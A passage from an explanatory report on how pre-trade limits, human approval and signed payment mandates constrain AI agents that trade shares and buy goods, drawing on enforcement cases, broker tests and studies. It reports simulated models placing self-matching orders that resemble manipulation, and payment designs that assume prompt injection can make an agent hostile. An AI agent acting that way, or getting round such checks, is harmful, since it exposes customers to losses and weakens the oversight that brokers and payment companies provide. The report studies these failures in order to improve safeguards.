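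Cowen had also set one of its volume limits at 500% of a share's average daily trading. If investors normally traded 100,000 shares of a company in a day, a single order for 490,000 would have passed that limit. The firm later cut the limit to 30%, which would have stopped any order above 30,000. Until July 2025, Cowen had no adequate system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*.

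FindKnowDo adds that in 2023 Cowen settled charges over the volume limit and the unreviewed overrides and said that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but they continued. FX News Group, by contrast, reports no relevant disciplinary history. The new settlement and a related one cost TD Securities $225,000 in total, or about $50,000 for each year of the violations, which lasted from November 2021 to April 2026. That seems too little to make a large broker change its priorities.

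FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a gap in another broker's checks that did affect the market. The broker had a check that paused customers' orders above 40% of a stock's average daily volume, but it didn't cover orders that stayed inside the firm. A coding error labelled one of the broker's trading algorithms as internal, although it sent orders to public exchanges. In January 2023 an order to sell 140,000 shares skipped the check, and the share price fell from $0.13 to $0.0002 in under a minute. Nasdaq cancelled 76 trades.

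Those shares were worth about $18,000 at the pre-crash price, so a retail customer could have placed the order. A dollar cap may protect the customer's account without protecting the market, because an amount that is trivial for a large company's shares is equal to several days' trading in a tiny company's shares.

### What a well-set limit still misses

Pre-trade limits don't prevent bad trades that fall within them. Suppose an AI agent buys and sells $1,000 of a thinly traded fund three times a day, losing 0.3% to trading costs on each order. The six orders total $6,000, within the order-value and daily limits in the earlier example of a $10,000 account. The agent loses $18 a day, or $4,500 over 250 trading days. A limit on cumulative losses would help more. Knight had one in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down automatically if they lost too much. A $500 loss limit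 would stop this agent after 28 trading days, although it could also stop a sensible strategy during a bad month.

Pre-trade limits are also poorly suited to catching manipulation. In spoofing, a trader places orders they plan to cancel, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. Each order can have a normal price and size, so the manipulation is visible only in the pattern of orders and cancellations. Firms therefore look for it mainly after the event, with software that raises alerts for people to review.

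These reviewers can become as careless as people who approve an agent's actions. The broker Velocity Clearing closed 98% of nearly 150,000 alerts about possible manipulation without investigating them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* (2025). Most of the alerts could have been false alarms, but staff sometimes closed hundreds or thousands in a day with no sign of a review. For part of the period, one employee handled the alerts alongside other duties.

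Velocity replaced its software in July 2023, and the new system produced about 15.2 million alerts. The firm investigated almost none of them. No realistic number of reviewers could have read them all, so Velocity needed better-calibrated alerts as well as more staff.

Instinet's reviewers similarly closed almost all of the alerts about possible spoofing before the market opened. The firm hadn't told them that it had placed two clients under heightened surveillance, so they lacked information and may also have paid too little attention. According to FINRA (2026), the surveillance software at Credit Suisse's US broker never received hundreds of millions of order and trade records, and the firm was slow to replace the faulty database after four audits had identified problems. The broker agreed to a fine of $7.1 million in December 2025.

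A third gap is that each account's limits apply only to its own orders, even when many accounts make the same trade at once. Suppose 100,000 customers' agents react to the same news by each selling $1,000 of the same fund within a few minutes. Together they sell $100 million, although every order is within its account's limits. This is plausible if many customers use the same model, and Robinhood offers its customers models from only two companies. A broker could monitor the combined orders of all its customers' agents, but it wouldn't see those at other brokers. Exchanges can restrict trading when a price moves too far, but only after the selling has begun.

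### How much do limits help?

None of these inspections or enforcement cases measures how much limits reduce errors or losses. Knight's loss would have been much smaller with a working limit on total exposure, but a single disaster can't show how much a typical firm gains from its limits in a typical year.

The trigger counts that ESMA expects firms to keep are a useful start, but 200 blocked orders could be 200 mistakes or 200 good trades. A firm would have to find out what the trader intended in each case, then estimate what the mistakes would have cost and how many someone would have caught anyway.

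Some of this is easy to measure. A broker could run last year's orders through a proposed limit to find the false refusal rate, which is the share of good orders it would have refused. It could also enter known mistakes in a test system to estimate the detection rate, which would depend on the size of those mistakes. Regulators could compare firms' losses from mistaken orders before and after a change such as Cowen's cut from 500% to 30%.

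### When setting limits becomes routine

People who decide on thresholds, exceptions and temporary increases should have more time for each decision than someone who approves every order, but the enforcement record suggests that they don't always use that time.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the US rule requires, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that this was a drafting error that the chief executive hadn't noticed. A supporting report with certifications from eight senior employees had a similar error. Approval fatigue is unlikely to explain a mistake in a document that people sign once a year. The signers may have treated it as a formality.

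Other decisions about limits come up often enough to resemble per-action approval. In a case that cost one broker a total of $675,000, reviewers received alerts about soft-blocked orders and could release the orders to the market. But according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls*, the firm hadn't written down how to evaluate the alerts, when to override a block or how to record the reason. Requests for temporary increases can also turn a limit into a routine approval, for example when a client asks for a higher limit every morning and an employee always agrees.

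FINRA recommends that staff record why they released a soft-blocked order, and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. The supervisor's review could become routine too, as Instinet's and Velocity's reviews of alerts did. For temporary limit increases, a simpler remedy is to have the software restore the old limit automatically. An employee then has to act to keep the higher limit, and forgetting to act leaves the account at the lower, safer one.

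Firms can also test a limit more easily than they can test a person's attention. FINRA recommends checking that hard blocks trigger when they should, which a firm can do by entering an oversized order in a test system. But a limit of 500% of daily volume could pass that test every time. Someone has to compare the limit with the orders the firm's clients actually place to judge whether it is sensible.

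## Tests and live runs of AI trading agents

Seven US brokers now let customers connect outside AI agents to live accounts. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, tested all seven with funded accounts. At six of them, an agent can trade without a person approving each order.

| Broker | Does a person approve each order? | Main limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | Yes by default; no in Autonomous Trading | In Autonomous Trading, only the cash in a separate partition, with no margin or short selling |
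| Webull | Yes through its hosted connection; no through software on the customer's own computer | The local software starts with caps of $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order |
| Robinhood | By default for its own agent, but not for outside agents | A separate account that the customer funds |
| Public | No; the customer can approve a whole strategy once | None that the customer can set; a separate account is optional |
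| tastytrade | No; the agent must first simulate the exact order | $50,000 of buying power per order by default |
| Moomoo | Only if the customer chooses this | The agent trades in the customer's main account |
| TradeStation | Yes | The account's existing permissions |

These terms change quickly. All seven brokers changed their offering between the end of July and the start of November.

The default caps are high for an ordinary customer. Neither Webull's nor tastytrade's would stop the $2,000 order when the customer had asked for a $200 one, and a $50,000 cap has no effect on an agent trading in a $10,000 cash account.

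tastytrade's simulation step is strict, but it checks something other than whether anyone wants the trade. The simulation produces a token that works for 60 seconds and only for that exact order, so an agent can't simulate buying one share and then buy a thousand. But the same agent requests the token and uses it, and tastytrade itself warns that this isn't human approval. If the agent simulates the $2,000 order by mistake, the token guarantees that exactly this mistake reaches the market.

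According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can read the positions and order history of all the customer's accounts but can trade only in its own account. Robinhood also says it doesn't supervise, monitor or audit outside agents, the ones that can trade without approval by default. Robinhood (2026) mentioned "spending controls" when it launched agent trading in May, but Inskip found no broker-enforced cap on orders. If Inskip is right, a customer with an outside agent can't count on a per-trade limit like the $500 one in the first section's example.

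The launch statement also promised that if a trade looks wrong, support staff can review what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. Robinhood may therefore have the record a check would need to spot an extra zero, but it offers to use that record only after the trade.

In Autonomous Trading at Interactive Brokers, limits on the agent replace approval of each order. The agent can trade only stocks and options on them, its orders expire at the end of the day, and Interactive Brokers limits how quickly it can submit them. Clients at first needed ten approved trades of at least $100 each to qualify, but they can now take a 12-question quiz instead. The quiz may screen clients better if it tests whether they understand what they are trading, since expertise helped reviewers in the experiments more than practice with agents did. But it also lets clients start without having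 reviewed any orders.

The same page warns that linking an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", gives it full control of the account without limits. This is hard to reconcile with the partition, unless the warning is about agents that log in through the website as the customer would. Such an agent could presumably get around the partition.

Most of these products also depend on the same few models. Chmiel (2026), in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, counted at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors that connected agents to live accounts in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's Claude featured in nine of the ten. Relying on the same models adds to the risk that many agents make the same trade at once.

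### One draft, reviewed by an expert

Inskip gives an example of what approving a trade requires of a customer. She told Claude that she expected an oil fund, then trading at $127.66, to reach $140 within two weeks. She asked it to draft a trade that would profit from the rise by buying one option and selling another. Two versions cost about $2.77 and $2.79 a share, and the second expired a week later. Claude chose the second, partly because it offered an extra week for almost the same cost.

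Inskip calculated that if the fund reached $140 just before the earlier expiry, the earlier version would be worth about $8.30 and the later one about $6.30. On a standard contract for 100 shares, the customer would make roughly $350 with the later version instead of $550 with the earlier one. The later version would be better if the rise came late, but this wasn't her forecast.

The draft order arrived in Interactive Brokers' approval tab, where it would have expired after seven days. The order ticket contained no errors, but the reasoning behind it was flawed. Inskip has 15 years of experience in brokerage and trading strategy, but a customer who relies on an agent because they don't understand options would probably have approved the trade.

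### An agent that revises its own strategies

*AllPath* records what one trading agent did over seven and a half weeks, with and without a person approving changes to its strategies.

Each strategy is a file that contains the reasons for holding a share, the trading rules, who may act on those rules, and whether the strategy is active. For example, a rule might be to sell everything if the price falls below $170. During market hours, software with no AI model compares the rules with current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Each night the agent reviews the day and can propose changes to the strategies.

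The system divides the checking three ways:

1. **Fixed code** handles what arithmetic can settle. It caps the value of each order and the number of trades in a day. It applies a proposed revision only if the strategy file hasn't changed since the agent drafted the proposal, the version number goes up, and the revision alters nothing except the reasons and the trading rules. The agent therefore can't give itself more authority or switch off monitoring.
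2. **The agent** reviews its own work, but only within bounds. In each nightly session it can use its tools at most 12 times, and none of them can place an order or approve anything.
3. **The operator** judges whether a proposal is a good idea. The approval screen for an order shows the current price and how far it has moved since the rule triggered. For a revision, it compares the proposal with the strategy as it stands now.

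The value caps never stop the agent from closing an option position, because a cap that prevented the owner from exiting a losing position would itself be dangerous.

From 11 to 27 August, all six revisions from the agent's nightly review waited for the operator's approval, and the operator accepted four. One of these repaired a broken limit. The strategy for Nvidia shares was supposed to stop buying once they reached a certain share of the account. But the file gave the limits as percentages, such as 12, while the system measured the holding as a decimal, such as 0.2 for 20%. The decimal could never reach 12, so the limit could not stop any purchase. The agent noticed the mismatch during its review and proposed a correction. Many of the limits that FINRA criticises are similarly too high to stop much.

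The operator vetoed the other two, although both had passed every code check. The agent had planned to buy after a fall, but prices had risen well above its planned levels, so it proposed buying near the current price. The operator thought semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for the next fall. Fixed code had no basis for choosing between these views, and it isn't clear that the operator chose correctly.

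With only six decisions, the share of proposals this operator would veto in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

### What changed without approval

From the evening of 27 August, revisions from the nightly review took effect as soon as they passed the code checks. The system would have gone back to human approval if the account had fallen too far from its peak, but this never happened. Over five weeks, 56 revisions took effect, 32 in the account with simulated money and 24 in a second account that copied the operator's real holdings and never sent orders.

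Each revision took effect within about two minutes. Under human approval, the median wait had been 8.8 hours, and one proposal had waited more than 80 hours over a weekend. Such delays matter little for a long-term strategy but would make many individual orders pointless.

The code checks rejected none of the 56 revisions. The checks may still have been useful, because the agent might have tried to widen its own authority without them. When the agent changed the prices at which it would sell, it moved four stop-loss triggers closer to the market price and five further away, so it did not steadily loosen its own safeguards.

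The agent also added 19 rules in this period, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days and a maximum of 17. *AllPath* interprets this as oversight that was delayed, not lost. This seems right for an operator who kept discussing strategies with the agent, but a customer who had handed over an account to think about it less might never have checked the rules.

The 11 removals also reflect at most eight separate decisions, because on 8 September the operator removed four rules of the same kind, which the agent had added to four strategies on 31 August. Those four removals probably account for much of the eight-day median. A removal doesn't prove that the rule was bad either, since the operator may have been reorganising the strategy for some other reason.

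In an account with real money, a bad rule could trigger trades for a week before anyone removed it. A broker could reduce this risk by giving new rules a small spending limit until the customer has reviewed them.

### Failures that passed every check

In the most worrying failure, all four live strategies had the status "draft" for several days, and the software that monitored prices ignored drafts. Their stop-losses, the rules that sell after a fall in price, were therefore switched off, yet every page displayed the strategies as normal. The checks missed this because each one examined a proposed order or revision, and none had been proposed.

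The operator eventually found the problem by hand and added a permanent "not monitored" label to the display. At Citigroup in 2021, a disabled check also looked like normal operation. Approving each action can't catch this type of failure, because the harm comes from an action the agent should have taken but didn't.

Two other failures came from misleading records:

- The system displayed the time at which it had submitted an order as the time the order had filled. The operator misunderstood the account's position for 17 hours as a result.
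- The broker returned a message that looked successful but contained no order number. The system recorded trades that had never happened, and five rules that could trigger only once were used up. The operator noticed while reading the trading journal.

Even a careful approver who relied on these records could have based a decision on incorrect information about the account. The system now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

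All of this evidence comes from a single operator, the paper's first author, who built the system, made the decisions, and interpreted them afterwards. The code and a daily journal are public, but the internal records behind the counts are not. The money was simulated, so the operator had less reason to be careful, or to panic, than someone who could lose their savings. Only 12 share orders went through the approval queue, and the operator approved 11. The record is therefore much more informative about changes to strategies than about individual trades.

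The market changed between the two periods, which also weakens the comparison. *AllPath* doesn't report the account's returns or claim that either arrangement was safer. It does show that a person can object to things that code can't judge, and that both the person and the code can fail to notice that a safeguard is switched off.

### Limits and reminders in a simulated market

A simulator can run the same market repeatedly with different controls. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran 1,680 sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and the model could place or cancel orders once a minute.

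In half of the sessions the model had to buy 40 lots (units of trading) cheaply. In the other half it was a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. A market maker can accidentally trade with itself if its new buy order matches its earlier sell order. Surveillance systems check for these self-matches because they can make a market seem busier than it is.

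Some sessions had pre-trade limits. The strictest set rejected self-matches, large single orders, orders at more than two prices on the same side, and orders that would take the model's total on one side above a cap. Some prompts also contained a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. The table shows the results for market making, where "lots traded" is the average number of lots that the model both bought and sold.

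| Control | Sonnet: sessions with a self-match | Sonnet: lots traded | Haiku: sessions with a self-match | Haiku: lots traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Strictest limits | 0 of 30 | 18.1 | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Both | 0 of 30 | 18.7 | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The number of self-matches under the limits had to be zero, because the limits reject any order that would count as one. Sonnet kept submitting such orders, and the software rejected 16. A broker that saw only completed trades would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped submitting them.

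With the limits, Sonnet traded an average of 3.2 fewer lots per session, a drop of about 15%. Most of this drop probably had nothing to do with self-matching. Of the 89 orders that the limits rejected, 63 broke the rule against quoting at more than two prices. Only 16 were self-matches, and nine exceeded the cap on total size. A broker that wanted only to prevent self-matches could have applied just the self-match rule and blocked far fewer orders. A firm would see this if it counted rejections by rule, as ESMA expects firms to do.

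The reminder worked quite well on Sonnet, with no detectable drop in its trading. But Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which reduced its trading by about a fifth without a detectable benefit. The reminder also seems to have confused Haiku. In 45 of the 360 market-making sessions with the reminder, Haiku gave at least one reply that the simulator couldn't read, compared with four of the 360 without it. Nandi and colleagues dropped these sessions from their comparisons of trading, so the reminder's true effect on trading may differ from what they measured.

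A customer who writes "follow the rules" in an agent's instructions therefore can't know what effect those words will have without testing them on the model the agent uses. Even with Sonnet, two of 30 sessions still had a self-match.

Most retail customers want an agent to buy things rather than make markets. In the buying task, neither model triggered a conduct alert, with or without limits. Sonnet bought nearly all of the 40 lots and Haiku about 60%, and the cap on total size lowered Haiku's share by another five percentage points. The limits had a small downside here and no visible benefit, but short sessions are a poor test of protection against rare disasters such as Knight Capital's, which trading limits are largely meant to prevent.

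The simulated market was also much simpler than a real one, and whether trading broke the law would depend on more than the patterns the simulator counts. Still, the whole comparison cost $18.60 in model fees, so a broker could afford to run something similar for each new model and to check how its own limits affect the trades customers ask for.

### When an order can lose more than its price

A cap on order value doesn't limit how much an agent can lose by selling options. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) surveyed the safeguards of AI agents that trade options.

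A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. Suppose an agent sells a put with a fixed price of $100 a share and buys another at $95 for protection, and the customer receives $100 overall. If the share price falls to zero, the customer has to buy shares for $10,000 but can sell them for $9,500. The most they can lose is therefore $400, after subtracting the $100 they received. If the agent leaves out the protective put and the customer still receives $100, they can lose $9,900.

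The agent can make this mistake even when it is right about the market, because both versions of the trade profit if the share price stays above $100. It might drop the protective option because it misread a request, or because it read that the protection was a waste of money. That could be true most of the time, since the protection usually expires unused. If the agent sells a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy shares, leaving out the protection means there is no limit on the possible loss.

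People make the same mistake. In 2018, after the price of natural gas jumped by 18%, a fund that had sold unprotected options on it told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

Wang and Saxena searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 215 projects for trading options with AI, 198 of them created in 2026, most within two weeks of a single programming competition. They then scored 26 systems on 18 safeguards. These were all eight broker connections they found, all seven eligible open-source projects with at least 20 "stars" (a rough measure of popularity), nine less popular projects chosen for their varied designs, and two research systems that can't place orders.

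A safeguard got full marks only if something outside the AI model enforced it. An instruction in the model's prompt got partial marks, because the model might not follow it.

| | Brokers (8) | Popular projects (7) | Less popular projects (9) | All systems (26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can trade without a mandatory human approval | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Can sell an option without protection | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
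| Can incur an unlimited loss | 6 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Verify news sources or cross-check market data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The less popular projects did best on pre-trade limits, but the researchers chose these projects for variety, so their total is weak evidence about similar projects. The two systems with the most safeguards had zero and three stars.

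Even the count of ten systems with a pre-trade limit is generous, because Wang and Saxena treat mandatory human approval as such a limit, which is probably why Interactive Brokers and TradeStation qualify. If so, tastytrade is the only broker in the survey with an automated limit that earned full marks. Webull's published code contained caps on order size but did not apply them to options orders. A customer who set a cap might reasonably have thought it covered every order. Instinet and Cowen had similar gaps.

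Four of the 13 systems that can incur an unlimited loss limit the size of orders, but this doesn't prevent such a loss. Only four of the 22 systems that can place orders calculate the largest possible loss from all the options in an order and refuse the order if that loss is too big.

Human approval of each order doesn't help much, because an order to sell an unprotected option looks like a routine one that pays the customer $100. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation both required approval of every order at the time of the survey, but customers with permission to sell unprotected options could still face unlimited losses.

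Interactive Brokers' Autonomous Trading excludes margin accounts, which clients normally need to sell unprotected calls. An agent that trades there without approval therefore appears to have a smaller worst-case loss than one that needs the client's approval for every order.

A broker can remove the risk of unlimited loss from unprotected options for all its customers by refusing to let agents sell them. Alpaca, a broker popular with developers, already refuses such orders from everyone, and Robinhood doesn't offer them. Wang and Saxena estimate that a ban only on agents would fix the problem at the other six brokers without any change to the agents. A customer could still lose a lot, for example by having to buy 100 shares at a price far above the market, but the loss would be limited.

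The survey is based on documents and published code, so a system may have undocumented safeguards or may run with its documented ones switched off. One researcher scored half of the systems and an AI model helped score the rest, but no second person checked how consistently they applied the criteria. The counts of unlimited losses show what the systems permit, but the survey found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing a customer's money.

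### Fixed code or an AI model as the check

Rule 15c3-5 already requires brokers to apply preset thresholds. The dispute is over whether to trust an AI model with the rest of the pre-trade check or use only fixed code.

*AllPath* favors fixed code, arguing that it is the only check nobody can persuade. A model that reads an agent's reasons, or the news behind them, might accept a bad argument. Wang and Saxena add that a model looking for suspicious text may find nothing wrong, because true statements can also lead an agent to a dangerous order. The order is easier to check, since code can calculate exactly how much the order could lose by the time the options expire. Inskip credits brokers only for what they themselves refuse, partly because customers may switch models next month.

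Fixed code also gives the same answer each time it checks the same action. Claude Code's automated reviewer sometimes gave a different answer on a repeat check, so a customer can't rely on it when planning what an agent will be allowed to do.

The case for using AI models as checkers is that fixed code can't recognise many important mistakes. A model that sees the customer's request could catch some of them, as automated reviewers for coding agents try to do. *AllPath* favours fixed code for this kind of check, but its record partly supports using a model. The code rejected none of the agent's revisions, while an AI model found the broken limit on Nvidia shares.

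Evidence on detecting misconduct is similar. Nandi and colleagues used an automated search to find trading patterns that escaped their fixed rules. A detector trained on data flagged all 2,400 sessions with these patterns, but also 15% of a legitimate market maker's sessions. If one session in a hundred involved misconduct, about 15 of every 16 alerts from such a detector would be false. A surveillance team with enough staff might tolerate that, but a check that blocked orders this often would make an agent useless.

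The two sides mostly worry about different errors. Fixed code is better at limiting the worst loss, and a model may be better at noticing that an order isn't what the customer wanted. A broker can use both if the model can only refuse orders and can't approve any that the code has blocked.

Two of the systems Wang and Saxena scored work roughly like this. In one, fixed code selects trades within its risk limits, and the AI model can then only decline them. The system also submits a sold option and its protection as a single order, so the customer can't end up with only one of them.

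Suppose a customer has $10,000 in an account with a hard daily spending cap of $2,500, and an AI model reviews each order to buy shares. If someone tricks the model into approving everything, the customer can still spend only $2,500 that day. If the model could also lift the cap, the same trick would put the whole $10,000 at risk.

A model that can only block orders can still do harm. If it wrongly blocks the sale of a falling share, the customer stays exposed to further losses. Orders that clearly reduce risk should be exempt from the model's veto, much as *AllPath* does not apply its value caps to orders that close option positions. Fixed code should decide which orders qualify, because an agent could describe almost any trade as reducing risk.

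No published study appears to have measured what share of mistaken orders an AI check catches, or how many correct ones it blocks, when it can see the customer's request. A broker could measure this by testing the AI on real requests paired with correct and altered orders before letting it block any.

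## Spending limits and signed mandates for agents that buy and pay

AI agents now shop for consumers as well as trade for them. Konrad's *Data* (2026) reports that Link, a checkout service run by the payments company Stripe, worked with about 200 agents in October 2026, up from about 70 in September. According to Birch's *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026), Meta said that shopping was the most common use of its agent Muse and that purchases averaged more than $200.

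A card payment passes through the shop, its payment processor, the card network and the bank that issued the card, and any of them can refuse it. But these companies don't routinely exchange a record of what the customer authorised an agent to buy, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). If a customer asks for something costing $9.50 and the shop charges $95, the bank can't see the mismatch. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has published a draft framework for agents' card payments and asked for comments.

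In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that once an agent deals with other organisations, whoever deployed it can no longer apply some of the controls on it themselves. A shopper's spending limit, for example, works only if a company that handles the payment checks it.

### Signing a finished basket

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a detailed attempt to give those companies something to check. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Version 0.2 added support for purchases an agent makes while the buyer is absent, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

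AP2 splits the buyer's authorisation into two mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out these steps for a buyer who is present:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed statement of its contents and price.
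2. The agent chooses a card held by the buyer's wallet provider, drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no AI model.
3. The screen shows the purchase to the buyer, who authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. The screen then signs both mandates.
4. The wallet provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
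5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current basket.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to that basket. The shop and the processor then issue signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a short code calculated from the shop's signed statement. If anyone changes the basket or the price after the buyer signs, the code no longer matches and the payment should fail.

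AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads. They therefore treat the agent as a possible attacker. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires every check to run in fixed code, even at a company that otherwise uses AI. This makes the approval step much harder to skip than one that relies on the model to pause, such as the purchase confirmation in Google's Chrome.

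The buyer can still approve the wrong basket without reading it. The confirmation screen also has to show what the buyer is signing. In one example in the documentation, the agent's request contains the screen's text separately from the mandates, so the screen's code would have to check that the two agree.

### Signing limits and leaving

A buyer who won't be present signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished basket. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The payment conditions can include:

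- a minimum and maximum for each payment
- a total budget
- how often the agent may pay, and how many times
- lists of permitted payees and cards
- the earliest and latest payment dates.

The open mandates also identify a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent, so a thief who copies them can't use them without that key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and presents both sets. The shop checks the conditions on goods and shops. The wallet provider checks the conditions on the payment, as does the card network if it takes part. A company that doesn't recognise a condition has to refuse.

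The agent drafts the limits, and once the customer has signed them, it can't change them without invalidating the signature. If a customer asks for a budget of $150 and the agent writes $1,500, the system relies on the customer to notice the extra zero on the trusted screen before signing. As with a broker's limits, a mistake at this stage affects every later purchase.

The documentation makes an error of this kind easy. It defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, so 20,000 means $200. It gives no unit for the total budget, and its example of 1000.00 appears to mean $1,000. A developer who assumed that both were in cents would write a $150 budget as 15,000. If a wallet provider read that number in dollars, it would allow $15,000 of spending, and the signature would still be valid.

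Two other protections depend partly on the agent's own software. AP2 forbids an agent from signing a second purchase under the same mandate while the first is unresolved, but wallet providers and processors only "may" reject overlapping purchases. It is odd that this check is optional, because AP2 is designed on the assumption that the agent could be hostile. AP2 also suggests guarding the agent's key with fixed code, which would help if the developer does it properly.

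The AP2 documentation recommends that the agent's provider give users a way to manage active mandates, but it doesn't specify how to tell every wallet provider that a mandate has been cancelled. The expiry date is the more dependable limit. AP2 recommends making it as early as the task allows, and the sample mandates expire after an hour.

### A week of groceries

Suppose a customer lets a grocery agent spend up to $150 a week at two approved shops and wants it to ask before spending more than $80 at once.

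AP2 can't express this directly. Its budget is a total for the life of the mandate and doesn't reset each week, while its "weekly" frequency allows only one payment a week. The simplest solution is for the customer to sign a new mandate every Monday, with a $150 budget, an $80 maximum per payment, no minimum gap between payments and an expiry on Sunday night. The customer can't usefully restrict which groceries the agent buys, because AP2's condition on goods requires specific products in specific quantities and doesn't work across several orders.

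The $80 threshold is also part of the mandate. A larger payment fails, and the agent has to ask the customer to sign that purchase directly.

The table is based on the assumption that the mandate's frequency setting lets the agent reuse the mandate after a successful purchase. This seems to conflict with AP2's general rule against presenting a mandate twice.

| Day | What the agent tries to buy | Result | Spent under the mandate |
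|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $62 of groceries | Goes through | $62 |
| Tuesday | The same $62 order again, by mistake | Goes through | $124 |
| Wednesday | $45 of groceries at the second shop | Refused, because the total would reach $169 | $124 |
| Thursday | $95 of food for a party | The customer reviews and signs it | $124 |
| Friday | $20 of groceries at an unlisted shop | Refused | $124 |
| Saturday | $24 of cat food for a customer with no cat | Goes through | $148 |

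Both mistaken orders went through, at a cost of $86, because each was an ordinary purchase at a permitted shop. AP2's standard conditions don't include the check for duplicates that US brokers must apply to share orders. The budget blocked Wednesday's order, which the customer wanted.

The customer also spent $243 in a week with a $150 budget. The party food didn't count toward the budget because AP2 adds up only payments made under the same open mandate. A wallet provider could instead count everything the agent buys, including purchases the customer approves.

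If the customer lowered the threshold to $50, they would see the orders on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, and would probably recognise Tuesday's as a repeat. They would need a threshold below $24 to see the cat food, and would then be approving nearly every shop, large or small. The budget is most useful here for limiting the worst case, because the agent can't spend more than $150 in the week without a fresh approval, as long as the wallet provider keeps an accurate running total.

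### Tokens and wallets

Other systems put the limits into the payment token. OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025 to let people buy things inside ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the shop's payment processor the card details with an "allowance" that specifies a maximum amount, one shop, one checkout session and an expiry time. The processor returns a token that works once. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* gives an example with a maximum of $100.

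The specification's example sets the maximum to the basket total, which prevents the shop from charging more than the agreed price. This limit doesn't protect against the agent's mistakes. If the agent puts ten bags of rice in the basket instead of one, the maximum rises with the price. OpenAI narrowed its use of the protocol to product discovery in March 2026, according to AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work*, so the protocol no longer shows how most ChatGPT purchases work.

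Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* shows that Stripe's own tokens also name a seller, a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* allows $10 and lasts a day. But in Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent creates the token from its own Stripe account and specifies the seller and the amount in the request. The seller therefore can't exceed the limit, but the agent's side sets it. Whether the AI model can set it depends on how the company running the agent has built its software. Forkast, a news site, reports that customers can set limits on these tokens and revoke them at any time, which would help if the agent's company enforces the customer's settings when it requests a token.

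Visa and Mastercard issue tokens that work at more than one shop. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, a Stripe executive describes them as "scoped to the customer's intent" and says that the card network does the verification and authorisation. A network is well placed to enforce a limit across several shops because it handles payments to all of them. But an intent such as "buy my usual groceries" has to be translated into amounts, shops and dates before fixed code can check it.

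ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced on 13 November in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), goes back to having the user approve each purchase. The agent never receives the card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Users review the items and the total, choose a card, and confirm with something like Face ID, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). The wallet is available first to Pro subscribers in the US. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so the design may soon need limits like those in AP2.

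| System | Amount | Shop | Time and cancellation | Who enforces the limits | Who can raise them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 with the buyer absent | A range per payment and a total budget | A signed list | Expiry date; the agent's provider should offer a way to manage mandates | The shop, the wallet provider and sometimes the network | The buyer, by signing a new mandate |
| OpenAI's delegated payment | One maximum, usually the basket's total | One | Works once, and expires | The shop's processor | OpenAI, by requesting a new token |
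| Stripe's shared token | One maximum | One | Expires; the customer can revoke it | Stripe | The company running the agent, by creating a new token |
| Card-network token for agents | Set from the customer's intent | Any that accepts agents' payments on the network | Set from the customer's intent | The card network | The customer, by changing the instructions |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The total the user approves | The one in the purchase | Each approval covers one purchase | OpenAI and the card companies | The user, by approving a larger purchase |

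Only the customer can raise the spending limit on Robinhood's agent card. The card also offers optional approval of each purchase, which makes it closer to what the grocery customer wants.

### Authenticating the amount and the payee

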